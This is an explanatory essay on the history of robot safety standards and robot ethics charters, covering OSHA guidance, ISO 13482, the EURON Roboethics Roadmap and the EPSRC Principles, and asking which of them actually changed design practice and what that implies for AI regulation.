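# Safety standards and ethics charters for robots: which changed practice, and what that means for AI

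## Robots, standards and charters before 2004

Robot regulation covers the rules that governments, standards bodies and professional groups apply to the design and use of robots. Since about 2004, the rules for robots that work close to people have taken two main forms, safety standards and ethics charters. A safety standard comes from a standards body and sets requirements that someone can check a product against. These cover hazards to control, safety functions such as a protective stop, and tests. An ethics charter, which here includes codes of robot ethics, declares values or duties for the people who make, use or regulate robots, and has no test of compliance. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now choose between much the same two instruments, so the record of the robot documents is useful evidence for them.

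### The robot behind the fence

Around 2000, factories had about 750,000 industrial robots, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in *The robotics industry world-wide* (2002), a short notice in the journal *Industrial Robot*. An average robot in 1999 cost a fifth of what its equivalent had cost in 1990. The typical machine was an arm, fixed in place, with a gripper, welding gun or paint sprayer at the end. A worker programmed it by driving it slowly through the movements with a handheld control, and the arm then replayed the stored positions. It generally could not detect a person in its path.

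Inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) work from a technical manual. Its January 1999 chapter on robots, *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, describes the usual arrangement of fixed barriers, interlocked gates, and devices that sense when someone enters. While the arm ran automatically, the operator was to keep every part of the body outside the safeguarded area. People went in to teach or repair the robot, often with the safeguards switched off. For teaching, OSHA recommended limiting the robot's speed to 250 mm per second.

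Many accidents happened when workers went inside the fence rather than during normal operation, according to Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites. OSHA's web page *Hazard Recognition*, which lists older reports, includes a case published in 1984 in which a worker entered a robot's range to do maintenance and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. Fences did not protect workers whose tasks required them to be near the robot.

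A barrier cannot separate a care robot from the person it is carrying or helping out of bed. Users at home and their visitors have not been trained as operators. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, eventually wrote a standard for personal care robots, meaning non-medical robots that help people directly by doing chores, assisting movement or carrying someone. The introduction to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) accepts close interaction and physical contact as normal in their use. Service robots that deliver or clean in public buildings pose a milder version of the same problem, since they move among people who never agreed to work with a robot.

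Factories had their own reasons to take the fence down. An arm can hold a part while a worker fits it, but only if the two share a workspace while the arm runs. A robot used in this way is a collaborative robot. The name describes the application more than the arm, and it promises nothing about safety. In the later edition of its manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the agency warns that direct interaction can increase the risk to workers, and that even a harmless-looking arm with a payload of 3 kg can do very dangerous work. (A weak arm holding a blade is still holding a blade.)

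The rules of the time barely applied to these machines. OSHA's 1999 chapter covered only fixed industrial robots and excluded service, mobile and prosthetic robots. The international standard then in force was ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992). Its replacement, ISO (2006), still excluded healthcare robots and service or consumer products, although it noted that designers of such robots might use its principles.

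### Writing a standard

ISO takes a standard through six stages. A proposal first goes to the national bodies on the relevant technical committee for a three-month vote. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five members must offer active support and nominate experts. Those experts then write the working drafts as individuals, not as national delegates. The committee comments on the drafts until it reaches consensus. ISO's member bodies then vote for three months on the draft standard and two months on the final text before ISO publishes it.

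To pass either of the late votes, a draft needs two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. A draft with 70% support on the committee can still fail if 26 of 100 voting bodies reject it. These rules favour text that few people strongly oppose. Revision can also be slow. Fourteen years passed between the 1992 robot standard and its replacement. ISO charges for the finished text. Its current standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025) has 223 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs.

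ISO standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. A manufacturer can ignore a recommendation and still claim to comply. This matters when judging a standard's influence, because a document full of recommendations can look demanding without obliging anyone to follow it. ISO presented its 1992 robot standard as "guidance on the safety considerations", while its 2014 standard for personal care robots contains both requirements and guidelines.

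### Risk assessment and the order of remedies

Robot standards build on general standards for all machinery, which are based on risk assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's newest machinery law, also makes this procedure a legal duty. The maker first defines the limits of the machine, including any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then lists the hazards within those limits. For each hazard, the maker estimates the risk from the probability and severity of an injury and decides whether the risk needs reducing. The maker repeats the assessment after each change, since a new guard can create a new hazard.

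When a risk needs reducing, the law requires the maker to apply remedies in a fixed order. The first is safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard. Protective measures such as guards and sensors deal with what design cannot remove. Information for use (warnings, instructions, training) covers only the risk that remains after both. Design comes first because features such as a gap too wide to crush a hand protect people even if they don't know about them, while a warning works only if somebody reads and remembers it.

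Many protective measures depend on a control system, which can fail. Functional safety is the reliability that a standard requires of the control functions on which safety depends. For robots that work without a fence, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives category 3 and performance level d, two grades from the general standard ISO 13849-1. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function, so designers usually build two channels that check each other. Performance level d means that the average probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour of operation.

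### What force a standard has

A standard is binding only when something else, such as a law, a contract or an insurer's conditions, requires compliance with it. OSHA's 1999 manual only recommended that robots comply with the American robot standard of 1992.

The link between standards and law is unusually explicit in European machinery law, which follows a model dating from 1985. Legislators write broad "essential health and safety requirements", for instance that makers must design moving parts to prevent contact that could cause accidents. European standards bodies then work out the detail. Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard in its Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", anyone who doubts the product has to make the case against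 it. The maker may use a different technical solution, but must then show in the technical file that it satisfies the law.

Most machines sold in the European Union do not need certification, which is a written finding by a recognised body that a product meets a standard. The maker alone assesses the machine, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. EU law requires outside examination only for listed categories, and for some of those only if the maker has not followed certain standards. For example, a maker of devices that detect people near a machine may assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an independent "notified body" must get involved. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to follow a voluntary standard, since doing so can spare them an outside examination.

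The 2023 Regulation replaces a 2006 directive that uses the same presumption on 20 January 2027. The changeover shows how much the law depends on standards. In October 2026, IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, an overview from a firm that sells CE-marking software, reported more than 800 harmonised standards under the old directive, while industry was still waiting for the first list under the new law.

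### A hand under a moving arm

Suppose a robot arm takes metal parts from a tray and sets them in a fixture on a table beside a worker. As the gripper comes down, it could trap the worker's hand against the fixture.

In 2000 the usual safeguard was a fence with an interlocked gate that stopped the robot arm when opened. Without the fence, the designer has to start with the worker's behaviour. DGUV lists things that people foreseeably do near such a machine: they reach in by reflex, lean over to watch, or pick up a fallen part. The hazard is clamping. Its severity depends on the force of the arm and the sharpness of the edges, and its likelihood depends on how often hands come near the fixture. The designer then has to judge whether the risk is too high.

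Safe design then means rounding the edges, keeping the load light and, if the task allows, rearranging the table so that the gap never closes on a hand. Protective measures come next. The control system monitors force, speed and position and stops the arm when one of them passes its limit. It must do this with the reliability described above. Numerical limits for contact with the body came only later. A trapped person also needs a way to get free, and DGUV suggests a switch that releases the arm's holding brakes. The instructions cover the remaining risks by explaining how to stop and retract the arm, who may enter the area and when to repeat the measurements.

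The safety paperwork covers the whole installation. A robot arm on its own counts as "partly completed machinery", because nobody can judge a clamping hazard without knowing the gripper and the table. The integrator, the company that assembles the system, documents the risk assessment, signs the declaration and applies the CE mark. In 2017, a system that met the two harmonised robot standards was presumed to conform to the legal requirements. An inspector can later trace the brake-release switch back to the requirement that a trapped person be able to get free.

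### Charters, and Asimov's laws

An ethics charter needs none of this apparatus. A government can issue one, as South Korea set out to do in 2007, and so can a professional society or a workshop of researchers. It can contain rules for makers (build robots that people can always switch off), users (do not use a robot to spy on your neighbours) or governments (settle who pays when a robot injures someone). It can also contain rules for the robots themselves, but a machine cannot take on a duty by being named in a document. Someone has to turn the duty into sensors, software and brakes, so a rule for robots is in practice a rule for their makers that leaves out how to implement it.

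A charter that forbids robots to harm people is correct, but it doesn't tell a designer how to protect a person's hand under a robot arm. However, a charter can raise questions that a list of hazards handles badly, such as whether an old person whose only daily visitor is a machine has lost something. Charters and safety rules do overlap somewhat, since European Union machinery law already requires makers to reduce the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause.

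The best-known rules for robots before 2004 came from fiction. In the short story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out three laws built into every robot. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. George Devol and Joseph Engelberger, who devised the Unimate, often considered the first industrial robot arm, in 1959, were fascinated by Asimov's stories, according to *OUTPUT*, an article on industrial robots in the arts. Both engineers and the public knew the three laws, so anyone drafting rules for robots could assume readers had them in mind, and could adopt them, amend them or explain why they were inadequate.

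Asimov's laws would not work as engineering. A robot that obeys the first law has to recognise a person, predict the results of its own movements and know what counts as harm, whereas robot arms in 2000 replayed stored positions. Asimov did not present the laws as a finished solution either. In "Runaround", a robot receives a casually worded order that would take it into danger and ends up circling its goal at the distance where obedience and self-preservation balance.

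### Four tests of influence

Standards and charters both attract large claims about their effects, so it helps to fix in advance what would count as changing practice, meaning how people design and deploy robots. Four tests seem reasonable:

1. One can trace a design feature to a particular clause of the document.
2. The document decides whether someone may sell or use a product.
3. Practice after the document differs from practice before it.
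4. The change would not have come anyway.

Tracing a robot's feature to a clause in a standard mostly takes reading, as with the brake-release switch. It is also the easiest test for a standard to pass without having changed practice, because a committee of experts may write down what good manufacturers already do.

Control over sale or use can be partial. In Europe, a maker may prove conformity without following a harmonised standard, but a company that finds the other route slow and expensive will treat the standard as a condition of sale. A charter could also control sale or use if a public buyer or funding agency made adherence a condition.

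Comparing practice before and after a document requires data on how many installed robots run without fences, what safety functions they have and how often they hurt people. Even a clear difference doesn't show that the document caused it. The price of an average robot fell by four fifths in nine years, and a fall that large can bring robots into new kinds of workplace regardless of what any committee publishes. The last test compares what happened with what would have happened without the document, which nobody can observe directly. The best available evidence is usually indirect, such as products that firms held back until a standard appeared, or countries and industries that went without one.

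A charter can set an agenda without changing practice. Even if it has no effect on any machine, it may lead a ministry to fund research or persuade a standards committee to take up a subject it had ignored. That can matter a great deal, and a charter is arguably better suited to it than a 223-page technical document that costs 227 francs. Practice changes only if the resulting discussion leads somebody to build or use a robot differently, and the charter then shares the credit with whatever law, standard or purchase turned that discussion into a design.

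## 2004 to 2011: declarations and codes of robot ethics

### Sanremo and Fukuoka

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist who heads the Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics) in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and launched it at a symposium in Sanremo in January 2004. According to Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, the school organised the meeting with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome, and philosophers, lawyers and sociologists debated with robot researchers for two days. Veruggio thought roboticists should address the ethics of their work earlier than nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had. Scientists in those two fields had done so only after alarming events, when the public in many countries was already demanding bans or strict controls.

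The Sanremo meeting gave the subject a name but did not produce a code, and its participants disagreed about what they were starting. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found that some considered their work strictly technical and took no interest in ethics. Others asked short-term questions, such as whether robots should follow social conventions, and a third group worried about long-term matters like the gap between rich and poor countries.

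On 25 February 2004, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed the World Robot Declaration. They declared that next-generation robots would be partners that coexist with human beings, would assist people both physically and psychologically, and would contribute to a safe and peaceful society. All three statements are forecasts about robots, so they require nothing of manufacturers or anyone else.

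The declaration also had a more practical part, in which the signatories called for "the establishment of standards" to make robots acceptable to the public, and for public organisations to adopt robots so that others would follow. Either could have affected what companies built, since a public buyer can refuse a robot that fails a standard. But in Veruggio's report of the main points, the signatories didn't name anyone to write the standards or buy the robots. When European researchers reprinted the three statements in 2006, they left this part out.

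Also in 2004, the robotics society of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, set up a technical committee on roboethics to promote discussion and support shared tools for managing ethical issues. The committee gave the new field a standing body, but it had no power over robots or their makers.

### The Roboethics Roadmap

In 2005 EURON, a network of robotics researchers funded by the European Union, paid for a project to map the ethical problems of the field. Veruggio's school coordinated it, and the participants met in Genoa for almost a week in February and March 2006. The organisers chose them for their earlier work on the subject, their "cross-cultural attitude" and their interest in applied ethics. Experience of making or selling robots was not a criterion. The project produced the Roboethics Roadmap, a 42-page document with contributions from more than 50 people. EURON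 (2006) marked the July release "restricted circulation". *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio), a conference paper for builders of humanoid robots, and *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), an article for a journal of information ethics, soon summarised it for a wider audience. Later authors also cite a 2007 version.

The Roadmap addresses "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", not the ethics of machines. The contributors looked about ten years ahead and set aside robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature. In the later Veruggio and Operto interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio rejected the idea of putting an "ethical chip" in a robot's hardware or ethical behaviour in its software. Holding people rather than robots to ethical standards avoids the main defect of Asimov's laws.

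The contributors also insisted that they were not writing a declaration of principles, because they were not an institutional committee entitled to draw one up. But they listed thirteen "principles to be followed in Roboethics", including human dignity, informed consent and responsibility towards the biosphere. The list closely follows the headings of UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, which EURON cites. Another chapter defines the kinds of ethical document, from the oath to the law. Under its definitions, a charter has a legal character and carries sanctions, at least in principle, while a recommendation is not legally or morally binding. Most documents called robot ethics charters are therefore recommendations by these definitions.

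Most of the Roadmap's own material is in its taxonomy, which sorts robots by the problems they pose for society. The eight fields are humanoids, industrial production, robot servants and intelligent homes, networked robots, outdoor robots, health care, military robots, and "edutainment" (toys, teaching kits, entertainment and art). For each field, the Roadmap lists benefits and problems and makes a few recommendations. Humanoids, which hardly anyone used, get several pages, while industrial robots get only two problems, job losses and "technical dependability", and two recommendations, both about retraining workers.

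The Roadmap states that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet "had to deal with dramatic situations". That same year, industrial robots killed four people in South Korea. They killed 11 there between 2002 and 2009, according to 주 (2011), in *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안*, a study of safety management for intelligent robots. In the accidents 주 describes, a worker had typically approached the machine to free a part or check a fault. The Roadmap presumably treated such deaths as a matter for safety engineers, which would mean that robot ethics at its start left out the harm robots were most clearly doing.

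The Roadmap ends with four general recommendations, all of which amount to discussing roboethics with more people. Under them, EURON would raise the subject with the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission; build a community modeled on bioethics committees; open a special interest group within its own network; and promote public discussion.

### A black box for a household robot

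In the Roadmap's most technical entry, under humanoids, EURON recommended that standards committees set up working groups to study rules for commercial robots on safety, security, traceability, identifiability and privacy. For identifiability, it proposed that robots should have serial numbers, as cars do. For traceability, it wrote that "we should provide for systems like the aircraft's black box", which would record what the robot did.

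Suppose an engineer in 2006 is designing a robot to fetch things for an old person at home. Adding a serial number is easy, and adding a recorder is possible because the robot already has a computer and sensors. But the engineer still has to decide whether to store camera images or only joint positions, how many hours to keep, whether the record must survive a fall down the stairs, and who may read it. Two companies could both claim to have fitted a black box, but one of the recorders might be useless after an accident.

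Two lines further down, under privacy, the Roadmap recommends encrypting sensitive data. But a recording detailed enough to explain an accident in the bathroom also shows the person there. Encryption keeps strangers from watching the recording, but it still exists, and the Roadmap gives engineers no way to decide between explaining accidents and not filming people.

The safety entry is even harder to apply. Under it, operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy "when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed". An engineer can build this control but can't tell from the text when to use it. The same chapter lists the unpredictability of robots as a problem, so the entry, read literally, would have operators limit autonomy all the time.

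Some entries are for people other than engineers. For robot servants, one recommendation is "Update safety and security standards". Another is to monitor the mental health of lonely people who live with such machines, which is a job for doctors or social services. It's a good recommendation, and a hazard list would probably leave it out.

The Roadmap's five headings were meant for standards committees and are quite good as a list of subjects for them to work on, so it would be unfair to judge the Roadmap only as a design manual. A committee could turn "traceability" into a minimum recording time and a list of signals to record. The Roadmap would then share the credit for the resulting recorder, but only if somebody could show that the committee had used the Roadmap.

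### Murphy and Woods's three laws

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, took a different approach in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). They kept Asimov's format and rewrote the contents:

1. A person may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
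2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and the first two laws still hold.

Robohub's *The 5 laws of robotics* recommends these laws as an update of Asimov's for modern robotics. The second law replaces obedience with responses that depend on a person's role, as they would in a workplace. A hospital robot should take instructions from a nurse and not from a passing visitor, but it should still get out of the visitor's way. The third law deals with the transfer of control, because a person who suddenly has to take over a failing robot needs time to understand what is happening. A test team could measure that time, but the law doesn't give a figure for it.

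The first law is addressed to people and relies on other documents to define the standards they must meet. In 2009 there was no international safety standard for personal care robots, so someone deploying such a robot could not have said what "the highest standards" were.

### The UK Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics. Fourteen experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drew up five rules, which EPSRC put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published the same text in a journal. They rejected Asimov's laws as unworkable and addressed their own rules to the people who design, sell and use robots. In slightly shortened form, the rules are:

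1. Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products. Designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's machine nature transparent.
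5. It should be possible to find out who has legal responsibility for a robot.

The commentary is more specific than the rules. Under rule 3, the group discussed whether owners could protect a robot against thieves, for instance with a built-in taser. It deleted a phrase that would have allowed "self-defence" capabilities and concluded that nobody should arm a robot to protect itself, a position that went further than existing law. An inspector could easily check for a taser, but the ban appears only in the commentary. For everything else under rule 3, Boden and colleagues relied on product safety standards, and they wanted standards and tests for robots as soon as possible.

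Rule 4 took the most time to word. Its commentary gives the example of a robot toy whose owner has become attached to it. The maker could then claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. The drafters accepted that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence, as long as people can find out what it really is. They suggested a visible bar code or a public database for this purpose.

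Rule 5 comes closest to describing how it would work in practice. The group thought that robots should be treated like cars, whose keepers are all registered in Britain, rather than like dogs, whose owners are not all registered. An injured person could then look up whom to approach. The group left open whether the rule should apply to all robots or only to those that roam in public places, and whether to use a central register or a searchable licence for each robot.

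Seven further messages for researchers cover the benefits of robots, the damage that bad practice does to everyone, public concerns, standards of practice, work with other disciplines, the limits of openness, and the duty to contact journalists who get things wrong. One motive, according to the commentary, was concern that irresponsible colleagues could put roboticists in the position of scientists working on genetically modified crops, "where nothing they say in the press has any consequence". Veruggio's worry about nuclear physics had been similar. Both groups wanted to prevent robots from harming the public and to protect robotics from public hostility.

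Researchers reviewed the Principles at a workshop in Sheffield in April 2016 and in a special issue of the journal *Connection Science* the following year. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, found that the Principles had "failed to create an enduring set of principles" and blamed an outdated idea of the human being. Gning, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, drew the five rules as a diagram, found that they overlapped, and doubted that they were sufficient. Rules 2 and 3 do overlap, since a maker who obeys product safety law to comply with rule 2 has already done much of what rule 3 requires. The University of Oxford's *Principles of robotics*, a project blog post on the workshop, is more favourable. It argues that in a field that changes so quickly, keeping a code open to debate is at least as important as getting it right.

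*Designing and Implementing Transparency for Real Time Inspection of Autonomous Robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017), an engineering paper in the special issue, covers ways for people to inspect an autonomous robot while it runs. Such transparency is the subject of rule 4, which Joanna Bryson had helped to draft. The paper shows that an engineer can apply the idea, at least one who helped to write the rule.

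### Addressees, verbs and tests

| Document | Who has to act | Verb | Could an inspector check it? | Follow-up body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Robot Declaration (2004) | Nobody named; robots are the subject | "will" | No | None named |
| Roboethics Roadmap, EURON (2006) | Designers, makers and users; many items for committees, schools or lawmakers | "should" | A few items, such as serial numbers | Proposed interest group; existing IEEE committee |
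| *Beyond Asimov* (2009) | People who deploy robots; then robots, so in effect designers | "may not", "must" | Only with the help of other standards | None |
| Principles of Robotics, Boden and colleagues (2011) | People who design, sell and use robots | "should" | Rule 5, if there were a register | None; a review workshop in 2016 |

Over time, the documents became clearer about whom they addressed, but their verbs did not get stronger in the same way. The declaration placed no duties on anyone in particular, whereas the British rules explicitly address people who design, sell and use robots. Each of the five British rules uses "should", which in an ISO standard would make it only a recommendation. Murphy and Woods wrote that a robot "must" respond "as appropriate", but the stronger verb adds little because nobody can say whether a robot has done so.

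To be testable, the British rule on responsibility needs a register, which is a matter of money and administration. The rule on deception needs someone to decide what counts as exploiting a vulnerable user. Money can't settle that, but a court or regulator might, case by case, as they do with misleading advertising.

None of the four documents had a body that could receive a complaint, inspect a robot or withdraw an approval. The only follow-up bodies were groups of researchers who met to discuss the text.

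### Citations, teaching, funding and products

The documents had a clear effect in universities. Capurro's survey *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011, since updated) lists conferences, journal issues and books on robot ethics, including an overview by Spyros Tzafestas (2016). The *Springer Handbook of Robotics* (2008), a standard reference work, covers roboethics and includes the Fukuoka statements, so engineering students could come across the subject there. Capurro also describes two European research projects on the ethics of new technology. One of them, ETHICBOTS, started in 2005, before the Genoa workshop, so the Roadmap can't have caused it.

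The paper by Boden and colleagues has 169 citations in an online index. Its afterword mentions an article in *New Scientist*, Wikipedia's page on Asimov's laws, and an influential 2015 paper on research priorities for AI. These are signs of attention, which the drafters wanted. Bryson's commentary, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017), has 17 citations. In a 2023 note on the web page for an earlier version (Bryson, 2016), Bryson told a doctoral student that the best five principles were now the AI principles the G20 countries had adopted in 2019.

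Research funding could have given these texts some force, and Europe already had a suitable rule. Applicants to the EU's research programme for 2002 to 2006 had to describe the ethical issues their project raised, and the Commission sent sensitive proposals to an ethical review based on the values in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Veruggio in 2005 and the Roadmap both quote this requirement, so it existed before the Roadmap and did not result from it. The British funders could attach a similar condition to their own grants, but nothing in the five rules or seven messages makes a grant depend on following them.

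A search found no robot on sale whose maker attributes a feature to any of the four documents. This is limited evidence that the documents had no effect on products, because companies rarely publish the reasons for a design, and an engineer may have read the Principles and dropped a deceptive feature without reporting it. But Boden and colleagues named no product when they listed the influence of their work in 2017, though they had good reason to mention one.

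### Questions before rules

The drafters would reply that this is the wrong test, because it was too early for binding rules and more useful to raise the questions before an accident forced everyone to face them. After news that South Korea was drafting a robot ethics charter, Veruggio argued in a magazine comment, *Model behaviour*, that a charter ought to contain answers and that roboethics was "still in the phase of identifying the real questions". Boden and colleagues likewise described their rules as a "living document" meant to provoke discussion.

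It was not too early to write standards for physical safety. In 2006, the year of the Roadmap, South Korea published national standards for service robots, with general safety rules and guidelines that included risk assessment. By 2008, as 주 reports, it had added standards for electrical safety, for strength under load, for dropping and twisting, and for the shape of the body, so that small children and old people would not cut themselves or get caught in a gap. Committees could write these standards because a household robot that pinches a finger raises no new philosophical question. The Fukuoka signatories, EURON and the British group all asked for standards too, and in their later interview Veruggio and Operto said that safety needed "a huge effort by the standard committees".

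The defence is much stronger for social harms. Nobody in 2006 knew how to test whether a talking machine makes a lonely person lonelier, and a committee that tried to set a limit would have had to make up a number. But Fiorella Operto, who organised the Sanremo symposium with Veruggio, acknowledged that computer ethics and bioethics already covered many of the questions these harms raised. There was also some experience to draw on, since Sony had sold more than 150,000 of its Aibo robot dogs by the time of the Roadmap. Some rules were possible too. The British commentary describes the trick of charging a family for a toy's invented needs precisely enough for a consumer protection agency to have banned it.

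Raising questions is also useful only if someone later answers them. In 2011, seven years after Sanremo, 주 judged that robot ethics outside Korea had reached agreement in principle but lacked concrete proposals. 주's own remedy included another charter and new legal provisions. Veruggio had hoped for more than debate, and the interview with Operto contains the claim that working on roboethics "means influencing the route of Robotics". The machines of the period show little sign of that influence.

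Only one of these texts, the Principles, has a documented influence on something an engineer might have to use. In a blog post, Bryson (2016) wondered whether the Principles counted as policy at all, given that they were "a web page" and an agreement among experts. Bryson gave much of the credit for making them policy to Alan Winfield, another of the fourteen drafters, who kept them in the public eye and joined the working group for BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots published in 2016. That guide lists deception and anthropomorphism, the subject of rule 4, as ethical hazards. The process took six years and depended on a drafter being willing to sit on a standards committee. Both accounts of this influence come from people who wrote the Principles, but the overlap in wording and membership makes it credible.

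## 2006 to 2026: a safety standard for personal care robots

In May 2006, two months before EURON released its Roadmap, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was planning safety guidelines for robots in nursing, security and cleaning. The Japan Times reported that makers would have to fit enough sensors to keep robots from running into people, use soft, light materials to limit harm in a collision, and install emergency shut-off buttons. Japan already had safety rules for factory robots, but officials thought the new robots needed different ones. They also expected these robots to become common, because Japan's falling population would lead to a labour shortage.

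Unlike the declarations and codes of the same years, these requirements each concern a part of the robot that an inspector can look at. But METI had not specified how many sensors a robot needed or how soft its shell had to be. It left the specifications to the makers, who were to consult users at places such as hospitals and event sites. It was also considering an independent organisation to test robots and a legal basis for insurance against accidents.

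A draft followed in 2007. According to UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), METI defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how severe it is, much as machinery safety generally does. METI also wanted every advanced robot to log the injuries it caused. The black box EURON had proposed was similar, but a list of injuries is much easier to specify. METI called for a panel of industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to write stricter measures, so it evidently didn't consider its own draft sufficient.

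### The life-support robot project

The guidelines did not create a market. Japan's Cabinet Office explains why in a file nominating the leaders of the next project for an award. No country had a clear safety standard or certification scheme for robots that work near people, and a company that sold such a robot risked an accident and damage to its reputation. No single firm could set up a public certification scheme. Firms that hoped to export also needed an international standard, since a Japanese one would not help them abroad.

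From fiscal year 2009 to 2013, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research, put 7.405 billion yen into a project on "life-support robots", meaning robots that help with daily life. Ten groups developed robots or safety components. Panasonic worked on moving people out of bed, Cyberdyne on its wearable suit HAL, Honda on a walking aid, and Toyota on a vehicle that a person rides. Daifuku and Hitachi worked on vehicles for distribution centres, which are not really care robots.

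While the companies built prototypes, research institutes worked out how to test them. The project opened a test centre in Tsukuba, near Tokyo, where staff could run a robot on a moving belt until something wore out, drive it on slopes, re-create its approach to an obstacle, measure its contact with a body, and check whether electromagnetic interference disrupted it. The centre was the independent testing body that METI had considered in 2006.

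Project members then took a draft to ISO. According to the Cabinet Office, Japanese participants soon made up half of those at the committee's meetings, and the rest came mainly from Germany, Britain and France. It says the other countries had no companies making such robots, so they sent professors and research institute staff, who argued from whatever came to mind. The Japanese had prototypes and test results, and many of their proposals passed. This account comes from a prize nomination, and the Europeans would probably describe the meetings differently. But people who had watched a robot fail a test plausibly found it easier to write a precise clause. Robohub's *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (2013) also reported that ISO would work from criteria the Japanese government had provided.

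### Three types of robot and fifteen groups of hazards

ISO published the result in February 2014. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), or ISO 13482 for short, was the first international safety standard for robots outside industry. It concentrates on three types:

- A mobile servant robot travels around and does tasks such as handling objects or giving information.
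- A physical assistant robot adds to a person's own strength or abilities. The user may wear it, like an exoskeleton, or hold on to it, like a powered walking aid.
- A person carrier robot takes people to a destination.

ISO excluded robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, flying and water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices, military and police robots, and toys. The standard therefore does not cover the robot toy with invented needs that the British Principles had raised as a concern. BSI, the British standards body, says in a consumer brochure that the standard does not deal with ethical issues. Critics later objected to this omission, citing privacy and dignity.

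A maker has some freedom to choose its robot's category, because the category depends on the intended use, which the maker states. In a later guide to applying the standard, ISO (2019) classifies an exoskeleton as a medical robot if it compensates for a patient's disability, and as a physical assistant robot if it helps a medical worker move a patient. Most makers want their robot to fit only one category, because two sets of requirements can contradict each other.

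The core of ISO 13482 is a list of fifteen groups of hazards: battery charging, energy supply, start-up, static electricity, the robot's shape, emissions such as noise and heat, electromagnetic interference, strain on the user, motion, wear, wrong autonomous decisions, moving parts, people who fail to notice the robot, the surroundings, and navigation errors. Under each one, ISO lists remedies in the same order as European machinery law. The designer must also look for hazards that the list does not contain. ISO asks for particular attention to the robot's wrong decisions, to users with different knowledge and physical condition, and to people or animals that jump out in front of it. (Pets can count as "safety-related objects", along with property.)

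METI's guidelines also included sensing, stopping and the definition of risk. These are common parts of machinery safety, so the overlap does not prove that ISO took them from METI. METI's injury log was less common, and it does not appear among the standard's headings.

### A fetching robot, eight years on

The Roadmap gave little help to an engineer designing a robot in 2006 to fetch things for an old person at home. The first worked example in ISO's 2019 guide is almost the same robot. The example robot is 1.5 m high, weighs 150 kg and travels at up to 1 m/s. It has a tray and one arm that can lift 2 kg. It brings objects, takes dirty cups back to the kitchen and pours drinks. At full speed its kinetic energy is 75 joules, about the same as that of a 7.6 kg weight that has fallen one metre.

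The first step is to set limits. ISO assumes a home with flat floors, no steps and no slope of 5 degrees or more. The robot may not handle knives, burning objects or anything very hot. ISO says these limits exclude some hazards and make the rest of the assessment easier. They also exclude some help an old person might want, such as with a pan of soup.

The designer then estimates each remaining risk. In ISO's example, the designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could notice it and get away. These four judgments give an index from 1 (low) to 6 (high). The manufacturer decides which index is still acceptable, normally with a written justification. ISO describes acceptable risk as depending on "the current values of society", which makes an ethical standard part of a technical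 procedure, but it offers no method for finding out what those values are.

To prevent collisions, the ISO standard defines zones that move with the robot. Sensors watch a monitored space. If a person enters the safeguarded space, the robot must respond, for example by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force. If the person enters the protective stop space, it must stop.

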